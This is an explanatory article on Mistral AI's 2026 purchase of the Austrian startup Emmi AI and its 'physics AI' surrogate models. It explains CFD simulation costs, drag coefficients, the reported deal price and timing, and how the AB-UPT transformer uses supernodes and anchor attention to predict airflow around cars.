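# Mistral's acquisition of Emmi AI and its Physics AI models

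## What did Mistral launch, and why do engineers want faster simulation?

Mistral AI is a French company that builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and adapts AI systems for business customers. Marchandon and Howcroft of Reuters call it Europe's leading AI firm. On 19 May 2026 it announced that it had agreed to buy Emmi AI, an Austrian startup whose neural networks predict airflow, heat transfer and stress in materials. On 27 May it launched such networks for industrial customers under the name "physics AI". On 3 December it introduced Crashtral, its first named model of this kind, which predicts how a car deforms in a frontal crash (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*).

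The acquisition and the models both concern engineering simulation, which means working out on a computer how a car, a wing or a turbine will behave before anyone builds it. Car makers have routinely simulated airflow since the 1990s, but they complain about how long they have to wait for results.

The computation starts from partial differential equations, which tie the rate at which a quantity changes over time to the way it varies from place to place. For air around a car at road speeds, where density hardly changes, these are the Navier–Stokes equations in the following form:

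ρ (∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + f  and  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the air, p its pressure, ρ its density and μ its viscosity, or internal friction. The left side is mass times acceleration for a small parcel of air. The right side adds up the forces on the parcel: the push from high pressure towards low, friction from neighbouring air moving at a different speed, and any outside force f, such as gravity. The second equation expresses conservation of mass, which here means that as much air leaves any small region as enters it.

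No formula gives the answer for a shape as complicated as a car, so engineers use a solver, a program that divides space into small pieces and computes an approximate answer in each. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) applies solvers to flowing air or liquid. In finite element analysis (FEA), the solver divides a solid structure into small elements and computes how each bends, stretches or breaks under load.

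### From a drawing to a pressure field

*DrivAerRim* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 904 simulations of the air around a full-size generic estate car, each with a different wheel rim design. They are a good guide to what a current CFD simulation involves.

A simulation begins with a shape from a computer-aided design (CAD) program. The solver needs a closed surface, which CAD files rarely provide because parts have gaps between them or cut through each other. Repairing a complex assembly by hand can take weeks, according to *Fluid Intelligence* (Ashton, Brandstetter and Mishra, 2025). Brandstetter co-founded Emmi AI. Automatic tools can wrap a new surface around the shape, but this introduces small geometric errors.

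Next, meshing software fills a large box of air around the car with small cells, which together form the mesh. Xia and colleagues chose a mesh of about 98 million cells. The cells are 1 to 4 millimetres wide at the car's outer surface, with ten much thinner layers against the body, where the speed of the air changes over a very short distance. Changing the number of cells changed the calculated drag coefficient (explained below), which was 0.0046 lower with 45 million cells and 0.0020 lower with 180 million.

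The engineer then sets the boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges of the simulated region. In this study, air entered the box at 140 km/h and left through an outlet at the far end, the road moved with the air, and the wheels turned.

The solver then calculates three components of velocity and a pressure in every cell, which makes roughly 400 million unknowns on a mesh of this size. It starts from a poor guess, computes how far mass and momentum are out of balance in each cell, corrects the guess and repeats. Xia and colleagues ran 3,000 rounds and averaged the last 500. This took half an hour on 2,880 processor cores of a computing cluster, or 1,440 core-hours. The solver outputs pressure and friction on about 4.5 million patches of the car's surface, and velocity and pressure in some 84 million cells of the air around it. These quantities are called fields because they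 have a value at every point.

Half an hour per car is close to a best case, with one body, one recipe for the mesh, scripts for every step and a large cluster at hand. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction*, give much longer times for the ordinary business of a car programme:

| Stage | Typical hours | What goes wrong |
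|---|---|---|
| CAD clean-up | 2–8 | Holes and stray edges in the surface |
| Meshing | 4–24 | Distorted cells, narrow gaps that the mesh misses |
| Solver set-up | 1–4 | Wrong boundary conditions or turbulence model |
| Queue for the cluster | 6–36 | The design changes while the run waits |
| Convergence and checks | 12–48 | The computation diverges |
| Post-processing | 1–2 | Script errors, inconsistent surfaces |

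The rows total between 26 and 122 hours. Ren and colleagues, who work at Baidu's cloud business and the firm IAT, call these values typical but show no measured sample, so they are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. Even so, the solver stage accounts for less than half of the total. A fast substitute for the solver that still needs a clean mesh would leave much of the delay.

### What an engineer wants from the result

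Drag matters most for the outer shape of a car, so few people need the pressure at 4.5 million points for its own sake.

Air acts on each patch of the surface in two ways: pressure pushes at right angles to it and friction pulls along it. The total force is the sum of both over the whole surface S, which Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues (2025), in *AB-UPT*, write as

F = ∮_S [ −(p − p∞) n + τ_w ] dS

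In this integral, p is the pressure on a patch, p∞ is the pressure far from the car, n is an arrow of length one that points straight out of the surface, τ_w is the friction per unit of area, and dS is the area of the patch. The minus sign is there because pressure pushes inwards. High pressure on the nose pushes the car back. The pressure behind the tail is lower than it is far from the car, so the push from behind is too weak to cancel the push on the nose.

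The force grows with the square of the speed and with the size of the car. To compare designs, engineers divide both out and get the drag coefficient:

C_d = 2F / (ρ v² A)

F is now only the part of the force along the airflow, v is the speed, and A is a reference area, usually the car's area seen from the front. The lift coefficient uses the same formula, but with the upward part of the force instead.

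Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, with the air density of 1.204 kg/m³ and the area of 2.16 m² that Xia and colleagues used. If the sum over the surface comes to 284 newtons, then

C_d = (2 × 284) / (1.204 × 30² × 2.16) = 568 / 2,341 ≈ 0.243

which is the average over their 904 rims. (They simulated a higher speed, but the coefficient barely changes between the two.) Pushing the car through the air then takes 284 × 30, or about 8,500 watts, which comes to 7.9 kilowatt-hours per 100 km. The best rim gave a coefficient of 0.233 and the worst 0.255. That is a difference of about 25 newtons, or 0.7 kilowatt-hours per 100 km, from the wheel rims alone, and the driver of an electric car would notice it in the range.

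Aerodynamicists measure the drag coefficient in steps of 0.001, called drag counts. In this example one count is 1.2 newtons, about the weight of 120 grams, and two rims may differ by only a few counts. So the work consists mostly of comparing designs. Ren and colleagues describe sweeps through dozens to thousands of variants, of a spoiler's height or the curve of the underbody, in which the order of the designs matters more than the exact coefficient of any one. A tool that overestimates drag by ten counts on every design still finds the best one, but a tool with random errors of three counts may not. They say engineers typically want a rank correlation above 0.9 before they trust a fast model in such a loop, where 1 means every design is in the right order.

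### Averaging the eddies or computing them

The amount of computation each comparison needs depends heavily on how the simulation treats turbulence. Behind the mirrors, wheels and tail, the flow breaks up into eddies that range from tiny to about the size of the car. Computing all of them is infeasible because the amount of computation grows with the cube of the Reynolds number, which measures how far the air's momentum outweighs its viscosity and is about 7 million for a car at 140 km/h.

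Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) models solve for the time-averaged flow instead of simulating the eddies. They usually represent the effect of fluctuations around that average as an extra, artificial viscosity. The rim simulations use RANS. RANS runs finish within a few hours, but they don't reliably match measurements where the flow detaches from the surface, as *DrivAerML* (Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues, 2024) points out.

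Xia and colleagues' wind-tunnel comparison gives an idea of the errors. In the tunnel, closing the openings in the rims lowered the drag coefficient by about 0.006. Two RANS models reproduced this closely, but a third predicted 0.022. Small deflectors ahead of the front wheels lowered it by 0.007 in the tunnel, and the best of four models predicted 0.010. Every model got the direction of the change right, so the models are more useful for checking whether a part helps than for choosing between two parts that both help.

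Hybrid RANS-LES takes more computation and is the most accurate method that the car industry uses routinely. It keeps the averaging in the thin layer of air next to the body and computes the larger eddies directly where the flow has separated (LES stands for large-eddy simulation). Because the computed flow now changes over time, the solver has to simulate several seconds of flow, in steps of tenths of a millisecond, to get a reliable average.

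DrivAerML is a public collection of 500 such runs on variants of one saloon car. A single run took around 40 hours on 1,536 cores, or some 61,000 core-hours. That is about forty times the computing time of one rim simulation, although the rim and car simulations used different software and machines. The mesh had about 140 million cells according to Alkin and colleagues, and about 160 million according to the team that made the collection. At the cloud price that Alkin and colleagues assume, 3 dollars an hour for 96 cores, one car costs about 1,900 dollars and the whole collection about 1 million dollars. Simulating the 904 rims this way, one after another on the same 1,536 cores, would have taken four years.

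Crash simulation, the main use of FEA covered here, also takes a lot of computing. In its account of Crashtral, Mistral says one full-vehicle run takes hours on hundreds or thousands of cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed models. Car makers do thousands of these runs over a development programme because each physical test destroys a prototype.

### What a surrogate does instead

A surrogate is a fast model that approximates the output of a slower solver. Engineers have long built simple surrogates by fitting smooth curves through a limited number of simulations to estimate the results in between. This works when a design has only a few adjustable dimensions. Emmi AI and Mistral build surrogates from neural networks, which take in the whole shape and return whole fields.

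The training material is a stock of finished simulations, each with a shape, its operating conditions and the fields that the solver computed. During training the network predicts the fields for one of these shapes, and a program measures the gap to the solver's answer and adjusts the network's parameters to narrow it. In its simplest form, training looks for the parameters θ that make the sum

Σ_i ‖ f_θ(shape_i, conditions_i) − fields_i ‖²

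as small as possible, where i runs over the simulations and f_θ is the network. Alkin and colleagues trained their model AB-UPT on 400 of the DrivAerML cars and set aside 50 others for the final test. Training took less than a day on a single GPU, the type of processor on which most AI runs.

Inference is the use of the trained network on a new shape. The parameters stay fixed, and the network computes the output in a single pass, which is faster than correcting a guess 3,000 times or following a flow through tens of thousands of small steps. However, the pass doesn't force the answer to obey the Navier–Stokes equations unless the designers have built a particular constraint into the network. Some researchers add the equations to the training objective and call the result a physics-informed network. Mistral's launch post describes a data-driven network, which learns from solver output.

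*Fluid Intelligence* gives an inference time of under a second for such models on a modest GPU. Even at five seconds each, the 904 rims would take an hour and a quarter. But somebody has to run the training simulations first, and those for DrivAerML cost about a million dollars, far more than the price of a day on one GPU. A company that had to buy 500 hybrid runs just to train a surrogate would need to evaluate more than 500 new designs before it saved money. A company with years of suitable runs in its archive has already paid for its training data, which is one reason large manufacturers are the natural customers.

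The Next Web's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026) describes the trade-off as a controlled loss of resolution in return for speed. "Accuracy" is probably a better word than "resolution", because AB-UPT can return a value for each of 140 million cells, but the values are somewhat off. That error is measured against the solver, which has errors of its own. A surrogate trained on output from the RANS model that predicted 0.022 would reproduce that figure, and a test against the same solver would count it as correct.

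### What the launch post of 27 May contains

Mistral (2026) defines physics AI as models trained on the results of solvers. Given a shape and its boundary conditions, or in some cases measured data, such a model predicts how the object will behave physically. The company promises full fields in one pass, in seconds, on a single GPU. It says conventional simulation takes hours to weeks of computing time per design variant. Hours is right for the car simulations above, but weeks is much too long, since hybrid runs on cars usually finish within a few days. Larger problems such as whole aircraft, though, can need meshes of billions of cells.

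Mistral says Physics AI differs in architecture and training from a language model that has been given simulation data. One model should serve a whole family of designs, not just a single part. Mistral keeps conventional solvers for verification and unusual cases.

The post describes three uses. In product design, engineers would screen thousands of variants in the time of one simulation, and models would propose shapes as well as evaluate them. Whether the number reaches thousands depends on which simulation is used for comparison. At five seconds per prediction, a surrogate could evaluate almost 29,000 shapes during a 40-hour hybrid run, but only 360 during a half-hour RANS run, although the RANS run used 2,880 cores rather than a single GPU.

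Tooling and process design covers how a factory makes the part. The surrogate would predict the combined effect of a mould's shape and settings such as material and process parameters. Engineers could then tune these together and find likely defects before anyone makes the mould.

The remaining use Mistral gives is the digital twin, a virtual model of a working machine or installation, such as a turbine, a battery or a power grid, that uses live sensor data to mirror its behaviour. Operators could use it to predict failures or to test a change without stopping the machine. A digital twin needs fast simulation to work at all, because a solver that takes hours cannot keep up with the sensors.

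Mistral lists aerospace, cars, electronics and semiconductors, energy and utilities, and industrial equipment as fields of application, with examples from crash safety to data centre cooling and the flow in underground reservoirs. It claims that the same class of model works across all of them after retraining or further training on the relevant physics, but gives no results to support this. It names four partners: ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, the aircraft maker Airbus, the engine maker Safran, and Siemens Energy. Mistral does not say in the post what any of them had done with physics AI by then.

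Mistral presents physics AI as one capability of its platform for large companies rather than a standalone product. The platform also includes language models, tools for training and for automating workflows, private computing infrastructure and the services of Mistral's own experts. The launch post contains no named Mistral physics model, price or benchmark table, and it ends with an invitation to get in touch. A day later, in *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), Mistral named the package Mistral for Industrial Engineering. The launch post cites a single model, AB-UPT, as evidence that neural networks can now handle simulations of industrial size. Researchers at Emmi AI had published that model the year before.

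## What was Emmi AI, and what did Mistral pay for?

Emmi AI was about 17 months old when Mistral agreed to buy it. DORDA, the law firm that advised the company on the sale, names Dennis Just, Miks Miķelsons and Johannes Brandstetter as its founders. They started it in Linz, Austria, in December 2024, according to Leaders League's *Mistral AI acquires Emmi AI in landmark Austrian deep-tech exit* (2026). Just was chief executive, and Brandstetter, a machine-learning researcher at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU), was chief scientist. Miķelsons is Latvian, so Latvia's state investment agency, LIAA, published its own announcement of the sale, *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (2026).

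The company grew out of university research. Leaders League traces it to Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) and to NXAI, an AI initiative in Linz that Sepp Hochreiter leads. Hochreiter co-invented the long short-term memory network, a standard design for processing text and speech until transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, replaced it.

At least one of Emmi's methods is slightly older than the company. NeuralDEM, a surrogate for flows of grains and powders, came out in November 2024, according to the news list that Emmi AI (2026) published with its statement on the sale. NXAI also had two law firms in the transaction, separate from those of the founders and the investors. It therefore probably had shares in Emmi or some claim on its technology, although Leaders League does not explain its role.

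In April 2025 Emmi announced that it had raised €15 million in a seed round, a startup's first substantial funding from outside investors. The money came from the venture capital funds 3VC, Speedinvest, Serena and PUSH. Paris-based Serena led the round, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid*, but Emmi and DORDA, which also advised on the financing, list the four funds without naming a leader.

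Emmi called this the largest seed round ever raised by an Austrian startup. Several press reports instead call it Austria's largest funding round of 2025, which is a different claim because it also covers the bigger rounds that older companies raise. The seed record claim comes from people who worked on the deal, who should know but also had a reason to advertise it. The Austrian economy ministry repeats the claim and attributes it to the company. Later in 2025, Emmi made the Sifted AI 100, a list of promising European startups, according to Advantage Austria, the country's trade promotion body.

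### Linz or Vienna?

Emmi was almost certainly based in Linz, although French Tech Journal and The Next Web both place it in Vienna. The Next Web cites Reuters for the news of the sale, but the Reuters story by Marchandon and Howcroft puts the company in Linz. So do DORDA, which handled Emmi's legal affairs, and the economy ministry, whose minister visited the company there in July. Emmi's statement says it started in Linz and its staff work in Austria, Germany and Lithuania. It doesn't mention a Vienna office.

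The Next Web asked whether the founders would keep working from Vienna after the sale, but Emmi was based in Linz. Emmi had already announced that Linz would become an official Mistral office, alongside Paris, London, Amsterdam, Munich, San Francisco and Singapore, and that Mistral would hire more people there.

### When did the deal close?

The two companies announced the deal on 19 May 2026. Emmi's statement and the Latvian agency's are both dated 19 May, and the press reported the sale that day. However, Mistral's own post about the purchase is dated 23 May, and on 28 May the company wrote that it had announced the acquisition on 22 May.

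Mistral (2026) announced a "definitive agreement", a binding contract to buy Emmi AI. Ownership passes later, at closing, once both sides have met any conditions in the contract. But many reports wrote that Mistral had already acquired the company. Leaders League was one of them, though it added that Emmi's staff would move to Mistral after the deal was completed. On 22 May, Invest in Austria, the national investment agency, still used the future tense in *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026).

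The deal seems to have closed within days. Both companies had said that the team would join Mistral in May, and on 27 May Mistral's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026) described Emmi's work as "now part of Mistral". Four months later, Mistral's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026), a post about a new site in Munich, dated the acquisition to May 2026 and said that more than 30 physicists, researchers and engineers had joined as a result.

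The sale most likely closed in the last days of May, though neither company has given an exact date. The September post does not prove that ownership had changed hands by then, because businesses often date an acquisition from the signing. It does show that the staff had moved by late September, which would be unlikely if the deal were still open.

### The reported price

Neither Mistral nor Emmi has published the price. The only specific figure comes from French Tech Journal, whose unnamed sources put the deal at close to €300 million in a mix of cash and Mistral shares. The article's headline, "+€300M", suggests a price above €300 million, but its text gives a price slightly below that.

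Other reports are compatible with this figure but vaguer. Invest in Austria cites insiders who spoke of hundreds of millions. Startupbusiness' *European AI hub*, which draws on the Austrian broadcaster ORF, gives a figure of the same order of magnitude and adds that most of the payment was expected to be in shares. These reports may all rely on the same few people, so they add less support than independent reports would. The price was likely in the low hundreds of millions, but the €300 million figure is a rumour and could easily be off by a third.

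If the €300 million figure is right, Mistral paid 20 times the €15 million Emmi had raised 13 months earlier. The investors' return would have been smaller than that, because a seed round buys only part of a company. The share the four funds bought is not public. If it was 20%, which is ordinary for a seed round, Emmi was worth €75 million after the investment, and the sale would have multiplied their money by four.

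The price is harder to state because part of it was paid in shares, whose value changes with Mistral's. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of around €21 billion, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. In a made-up example, €200 million of the €300 million was in shares, and the two sides valued Mistral at €12 billion in May. If the €21 billion includes the new money, the shares that existed before the round were worth €18 billion, 1.5 times Mistral's value in May. The €200 million in shares would then be worth €300 million, and the whole payment €400 million. Later reports of a higher price for Emmi may therefore describe the same deal.

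Emmi was the second of three companies that Mistral bought in 2026. The first was Koyeb, a cloud infrastructure firm whose technology helps Mistral run AI models for its customers. The third was Pimento, a Paris startup that generates advertisements with AI. According to *Mistral investit des millions pour racheter...une boite de pub* (Belfiore, 2026), Mistral wanted Pimento's developers for Vibe, its AI assistant.

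| Company | Month (2026) | Business | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | February | Cloud infrastructure | €24.3 million, an estimate |
| Emmi AI | May | Physics AI | Close to €300 million, from unnamed sources |
| Pimento | September | AI-generated advertising | Several million euros |

The Koyeb figure is French Tech Journal's estimate of the company's value, and Mistral may have paid more or less. Emmi probably cost about twelve times as much as Koyeb, and it cost several times as much even allowing for large errors in both figures.

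### People, methods, code and customers

The Next Web expected the price per employee to become clear once the companies disclosed the terms, but they haven't disclosed them. At the rumoured price of €300 million, Mistral would have paid a little under €10 million for each of Emmi's researchers and engineers, who numbered somewhat more than 30. Whether that is a sensible measure of the purchase depends on what else Mistral got.

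Most of Emmi's known methods were already public by the time of the sale. NeuralDEM had been out for a year and a half, and Emmi released the model and its training data as open source in September 2025. Emmi presented AB-UPT, its model for airflow around cars, in June 2025. Mistral's list of the published research behind physics AI also includes a December 2025 paper on flow near the speed of sound. Any competitor with competent engineers could read these papers and build on them both before and after the sale.

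The announcements mention no patents, though patents could in principle have kept competitors away. Under European law, inventors generally can't patent something they have already published, so Emmi would have had to file before publishing each paper.

A competitor could also rebuild a published model for a small fraction of the reported price, even if getting it right took ten times the roughly $1 million spent on the AB-UPT car results.

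So Mistral was paying mainly for things that are not in the papers, most obviously the staff. They came from eleven countries, by the economy ministry's count. According to the original announcement, they would join Science, the part of Mistral that does research, and Applied AI, the part that works with customers. That split makes sense for this technology. A paper describes how the network works, but somebody still has to turn a manufacturer's archive of old simulations into usable training data, decide which quantities the model should predict, and find out where it goes wrong. Few people have done this several times. Mistral could have recruited them one at a time, but the purchase gave it a team that already worked together.

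Ownership also gave Mistral whatever work Emmi had not released. A company like this normally has private code for preparing data and training models, networks trained for particular uses, and unfinished research. Neither company has published an inventory, so outsiders can't tell how much of this Emmi had. Mistral also gained a say in what the team publishes from now on, which may be the most noticeable change for competitors that relied on Emmi's papers.

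In its announcement, Mistral also said it wants AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by using software, to operate existing engineering tools. It expects Emmi's models to complement its own language models in building agents for engineers. Such an agent could propose a shape, get a drag estimate from a surrogate within seconds, change the shape and try again. This combination would be less useful to a company that only sells surrogates, so Mistral may have had reason to pay more for Emmi than others would.

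The announcement also mentions "leveraging unique industrial data", but does not specify whose data. Emmi may have trained models on customers' simulations. Manufacturers guard these closely because they contain unreleased designs, and would not usually let a supplier's new owner use them for other purposes. Mistral therefore probably acquired experience with such data rather than the data itself.

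Emmi's customers seem to have been a smaller part of the purchase. In the joint announcement, Brandstetter said Emmi had worked on keeping power grids stable in real time, simulating injection moulding (pressing molten plastic into a mould) and testing the safety of cars. But neither Emmi nor Mistral named a customer when they announced the sale.

Emmi's staff could build the fast simulation that Mistral's large industrial customers wanted. Nine days after the announcement, Mistral wrote that ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, had started working with it on the design of high-performance parts, on surrogate models and on control loops, the automatic systems that keep a machine at its target settings. In the same post, Mistral described another collaboration, on AI models that reason about engineering data for uses such as crash simulation. Companies of this size do not start such projects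 within nine days, so the talks must have begun before the sale.

### The team, the Linz office and the code since May

Emmi kept its name at least for a while. On 22 July the Austrian economy minister, Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer, and the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, visited the company in Linz. The ministry's press release, APA-OTS's *Hattmannsdorfer und Pröll* (2026), describes Emmi as a Linz technology company with more than 30 researchers and engineers. It doesn't explicitly state that Mistral had bought Emmi. The closest it comes is Hattmannsdorfer's praise for European AI companies like Mistral that build on Austrian research and strengthen it.

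The sale could nevertheless have closed by July. An acquired company usually continues to exist as a legal entity, often under the same name, and a ministry promoting Austrian technology has little reason to emphasize the French parent. The visit shows that the Linz site was still running two months after the deal, with Brandstetter still there as chief scientist. He told the visitors that Austria offered good conditions, but that growing technology companies also needed access to financing.

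It is harder to tell whether the team has grown or shrunk. "More than 30" appears in the May announcement, the ministry's July release and Mistral's September post, and was probably copied from one to the next. The figure would not show whether a few people had joined or left in the meantime.

Much of Mistral's visible investment in physics AI since then has gone to Munich. On 28 September it opened what it calls its German hub there, which has research teams for physics AI and industrial AI, and engineers who work directly with customers. Mistral is also recruiting in the region. In a research partnership with the Technical University of Munich, Mistral and Nikolaus Adams's group will use the university's wind tunnel to develop digital twins for car aerodynamics. The plan is to predict the airflow in real time by combining CFD results computed beforehand with live sensor readings from the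 tunnel, which do not share the CFD solver's errors.

In its Munich post, Mistral credits the Emmi acquisition for its expertise but does not mention Linz. Mistral already listed Munich as an office in May, before the hub opened, so it did not have to choose between the two cities. But new physics AI staff can now join a larger Mistral site close to BMW, which is working with Mistral on crash simulation. Mistral has not said how it divides the research between Munich and Linz.

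Mistral also did not say in its May announcement or the Munich post what it would do with Emmi's open-source code. A new owner can stop maintaining the code or keep later versions private, but it generally cannot take back what Emmi has already released, because open-source licences normally remain valid for existing copies. Engineers who downloaded NeuralDEM in 2025 can therefore keep using it under the same terms, but they have no assurance of updates.

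Emmi already had some experience in the field Mistral chose for Crashtral, its crash-prediction model. Car safety testing was one of the three problems Brandstetter listed in May.

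## How does the model predict airflow from a shape?

AB-UPT, the model Mistral cites in its launch post, is a transformer, like a chatbot's language model, but it processes points on a car and in the air around it instead of pieces of text. It predicts pressure and friction on the car's surface, and pressure, velocity and vorticity (how fast the air spins at a point) in the surrounding air. The version for the DrivAerML cars has 8.8 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model.

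### Tokens and attention

A transformer turns each piece of its input into a token, here a list of 192 numbers. The token for a point in the air starts as an encoding of only the point's coordinates. Each layer adds information to it, and the last layer converts the result into the physical quantities at that point.

Most of this information has to come from other places. The pressure behind a car depends on the slope of the rear window, the shape of the underbody and much else upstream. Attention is the operation that brings it in. The network multiplies each token by three matrices, whose entries it learned in training, and gets three vectors called the query, the key and the value. The queries of all tokens form the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values form K and V in the same way. Attention then computes

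Z = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of each query and key. For a single token i, the formula amounts to a weighted average of all the values:

z_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j,  with  w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m/√d)

The weight w_ij grows with how well the query of token i matches the key of token j. Suppose d is 4 and a token behind the car has match scores of 4, 2 and 0 with three other tokens. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token behind the car therefore gets two thirds of its new information from the first token. Without the division by √d, long vectors would produce such large scores that one token would get nearly all the weight.

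A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Attention and this network together form a block, and AB-UPT passes its surface and volume tokens through twelve blocks. It also rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on the coordinates of their points, a technique called rotary position embedding. The match between two tokens then depends on the distance and direction between their points, so the network can apply what it has learned about one part of the flow to another.

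Attention needs a score for every pair of tokens. With one token for each of the 140 million cells in a DrivAerML mesh, that makes 2 × 10¹⁶ scores in every layer. At two bytes each, they would fill 39 million gigabytes, the memory of almost half a million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Modern attention code avoids storing the scores, but it still has to compute them, which takes about 768 arithmetic operations per pair in a network of this width. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need ten hours per layer and five days for all twelve layers. The simulation that the model is supposed to replace took 40 hours, though it ran on 1,536 processor cores. Training would take the GPU more than 8,000 years, because it repeats the computation 200,000 times (500 passes through 400 cars) and each repetition takes about three times as long as a prediction.

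### From the shape to supernodes

*NeuralCFD* (Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the AB-UPT paper, points out that 27 design parameters are enough to describe a wide range of ordinary car shapes, while the flow around each car fills a mesh of more than a hundred million cells. Much of AB-UPT's design follows from this difference. Because the shape is much simpler than the flow, a network can spend little computation on the shape and most of it on the flow.

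AB-UPT begins with about 65,000 points on the surface of the car. It picks 16,384 of them at random as supernodes and gathers the neighbourhood of each into one token. Alkin, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Physics Transformers*, introduced this step, which they call supernode pooling. For a supernode at position x_i, it has the form

s_i = pool φ(x_j − x_i, |x_j − x_i|)  over all points x_j with |x_j − x_i| < r

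where φ is a small learned network and "pool" combines its outputs into one vector. The radius r is 0.25, presumably in metres. The network receives the position of each neighbour relative to the supernode, so a sharp edge produces the same output on the bonnet as on the boot. AB-UPT adds the supernode's own position afterwards. Image-recognition transformers do something similar when they turn small squares of pixels into tokens and then attach the location of each square.

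The 16,384 supernode tokens pass through a single attention block, which combines information from all parts of the shape. Alkin and colleagues tried two and four blocks and twice as many surface points, but none of these changes reduced the test error. Removing the shape encoder raised the test loss by only 3.5%, probably because the model also receives thousands of other points on the car's surface, whose coordinates already describe much of its shape.

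### Three branches

The shape encoder is one of three branches. The others predict the fields on the surface and in the volume of air, and each has its own tokens. In the DrivAerML version, a surface or volume token takes the following route:

1. One block of cross-attention brings in the shape. Cross-attention uses the same formula as before, but the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another, here the supernodes.
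2. Four blocks alternate between cross-attention and self-attention. In the cross-attention blocks, surface tokens draw on volume tokens and volume tokens on surface tokens. In the self-attention blocks, the tokens of each branch draw only on one another.
3. Seven blocks of self-attention follow within each branch.
4. A linear layer, which is a single matrix multiplication, turns each surface token into four numbers (pressure and three components of friction) and each volume token into seven (pressure, three components of velocity and three of vorticity).

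The exchange in the middle makes physical sense, because the air's motion near the body determines the pressure and friction on it, while the body forces the air to flow around it. However, it contributed little in the DrivAerML tests. When Alkin and colleagues added it to branches that had been separate, the surface pressure error stayed the same and the velocity error fell by about 2%. Giving each branch its own parameters in the later blocks improved the surface pressure predictions much more. In the earlier blocks, surface and volume tokens share one set of parameters. The later blocks and the linear layer form the decoder, which converts the shared representation into surface or volume fields.

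Splitting the tokens also saves computation. If 16,384 surface tokens and as many volume tokens all attended to each other, every layer would need about 1.1 billion pairs. The split halves that number, and it cut training time by about a third.

The network also needs the operating conditions as input when they vary. All DrivAerML cars are simulated in the same wind, so their shape is enough. For aircraft wings, which would matter to *Physics AI* customers such as Airbus, the airflow also depends on the wing's angle and speed. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2025) tested the architecture on simulations in which both vary. Alkin and colleagues' published code accepts such values as an optional input.

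### Anchor attention

Even with separate branches, full attention among 140 million volume points is out of the question. AB-UPT therefore selects a small random sample of M points in each branch, the anchors, and lets only these attend to each other. Every other point at which somebody wants a prediction is a query point. It goes through the same blocks with the same parameters, but it draws information only from the anchors. If the subscript A stands for anchors and P for query points, the two operations are

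Z_A = softmax(Q_A K_Aᵀ/√d) V_A

Z_P = softmax(Q_P K_Aᵀ/√d) V_A

No keys or values of query points appear in either formula. Query points therefore have no influence on the anchors or on each other.

| Scheme | Pairs per layer | N = 140 million, M = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Every point attends to every point | N² | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Anchors alone | M² | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| Anchors plus all query points | M² + (N − M)M = MN | 2.3 × 10¹² |

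This reduces the computation by a factor of N/M, or about 8,500. Computation now grows in proportion to the number of points, so a mesh with twice as many points takes twice as long rather than four times as long. The reduction is even larger in training, because the network can learn from the anchors alone. Alkin and colleagues left out the query points and compared predictions with the solver's results only at 16,384 surface anchors and 16,384 volume anchors, sampled afresh each time. This shortened 100 training steps from 19.4 to 11.5 seconds, but predictions were slightly worse at query points than at anchors, with a 0.37% higher test loss.

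One anchor can stand in for 8,500 cells because AB-UPT has learned from finished simulations how the flow at one place relates to the shape and to the flow elsewhere, and a sparse sample can be enough for that. A solver, by contrast, needs small cells because it computes each one from its immediate neighbours, and large cells would make those local calculations inaccurate. Anchors drawn at random from the cells of a simulation mesh are also denser where it matters, near the body and in the wake, because engineers have made the cells there small. Alkin, Fürst and colleagues describe the same effect for supernodes as an implicit form of importance sampling.

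Anchor attention predicts the fields at query points more accurately than interpolating between the nearest anchors. Alkin and colleagues compared the two methods on AhmedML, a collection of simulations of simple car-like blocks. When they predicted the fields at the anchors and interpolated between the three nearest ones, the squared error was ten times higher for velocity and 14 times higher for vorticity than with anchor attention.

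More anchors improve the predictions, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the number from about 4,000 to 8,000 lowered the test loss by 8%, while doubling it from 32,000 to 64,000 lowered it by only 2%. With 131,000 anchors in training, the model began to overfit, fitting its training cars better but new cars worse. About 65,000 anchors are therefore enough for DrivAerML, but that dataset consists of variants of one saloon car, and a set of very different vehicles might need more. Because the anchors attend to each other in pairs, using four times as many takes 16 times the computation for attention among them. Alkin and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely large number of anchors would require a different kind of attention.

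Because the anchors are sampled randomly, two runs on the same car give slightly different results. Alkin and colleagues averaged their test results over ten runs partly for this reason. An engineer comparing designs a few drag counts apart would have to check that the difference is larger than this noise. In *Function-Space Transformer with Adaptive Anchors*, Sang and Rooshenas (2026) instead use the network to set the anchor positions based on the input, so that the anchors can cluster around a sharp front in the solution. They tested this method on two standard equations and on image classification, but not on cars.

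Transolver, a competing design, avoids N² operations by assigning each mesh point, in varying proportions, to a small number K of learned "slices". It applies attention to the slices and passes the results back to the points. This takes about NK operations, so the computation is also proportional to the number of points. But *GAIA* (2026) explains that the same points form the slices and receive the results, so the input and output must share one set of points. According to *Transolver-3* (2026), memory typically limits the original version to about 700,000 cells. A successor spreads larger meshes over several GPUs.

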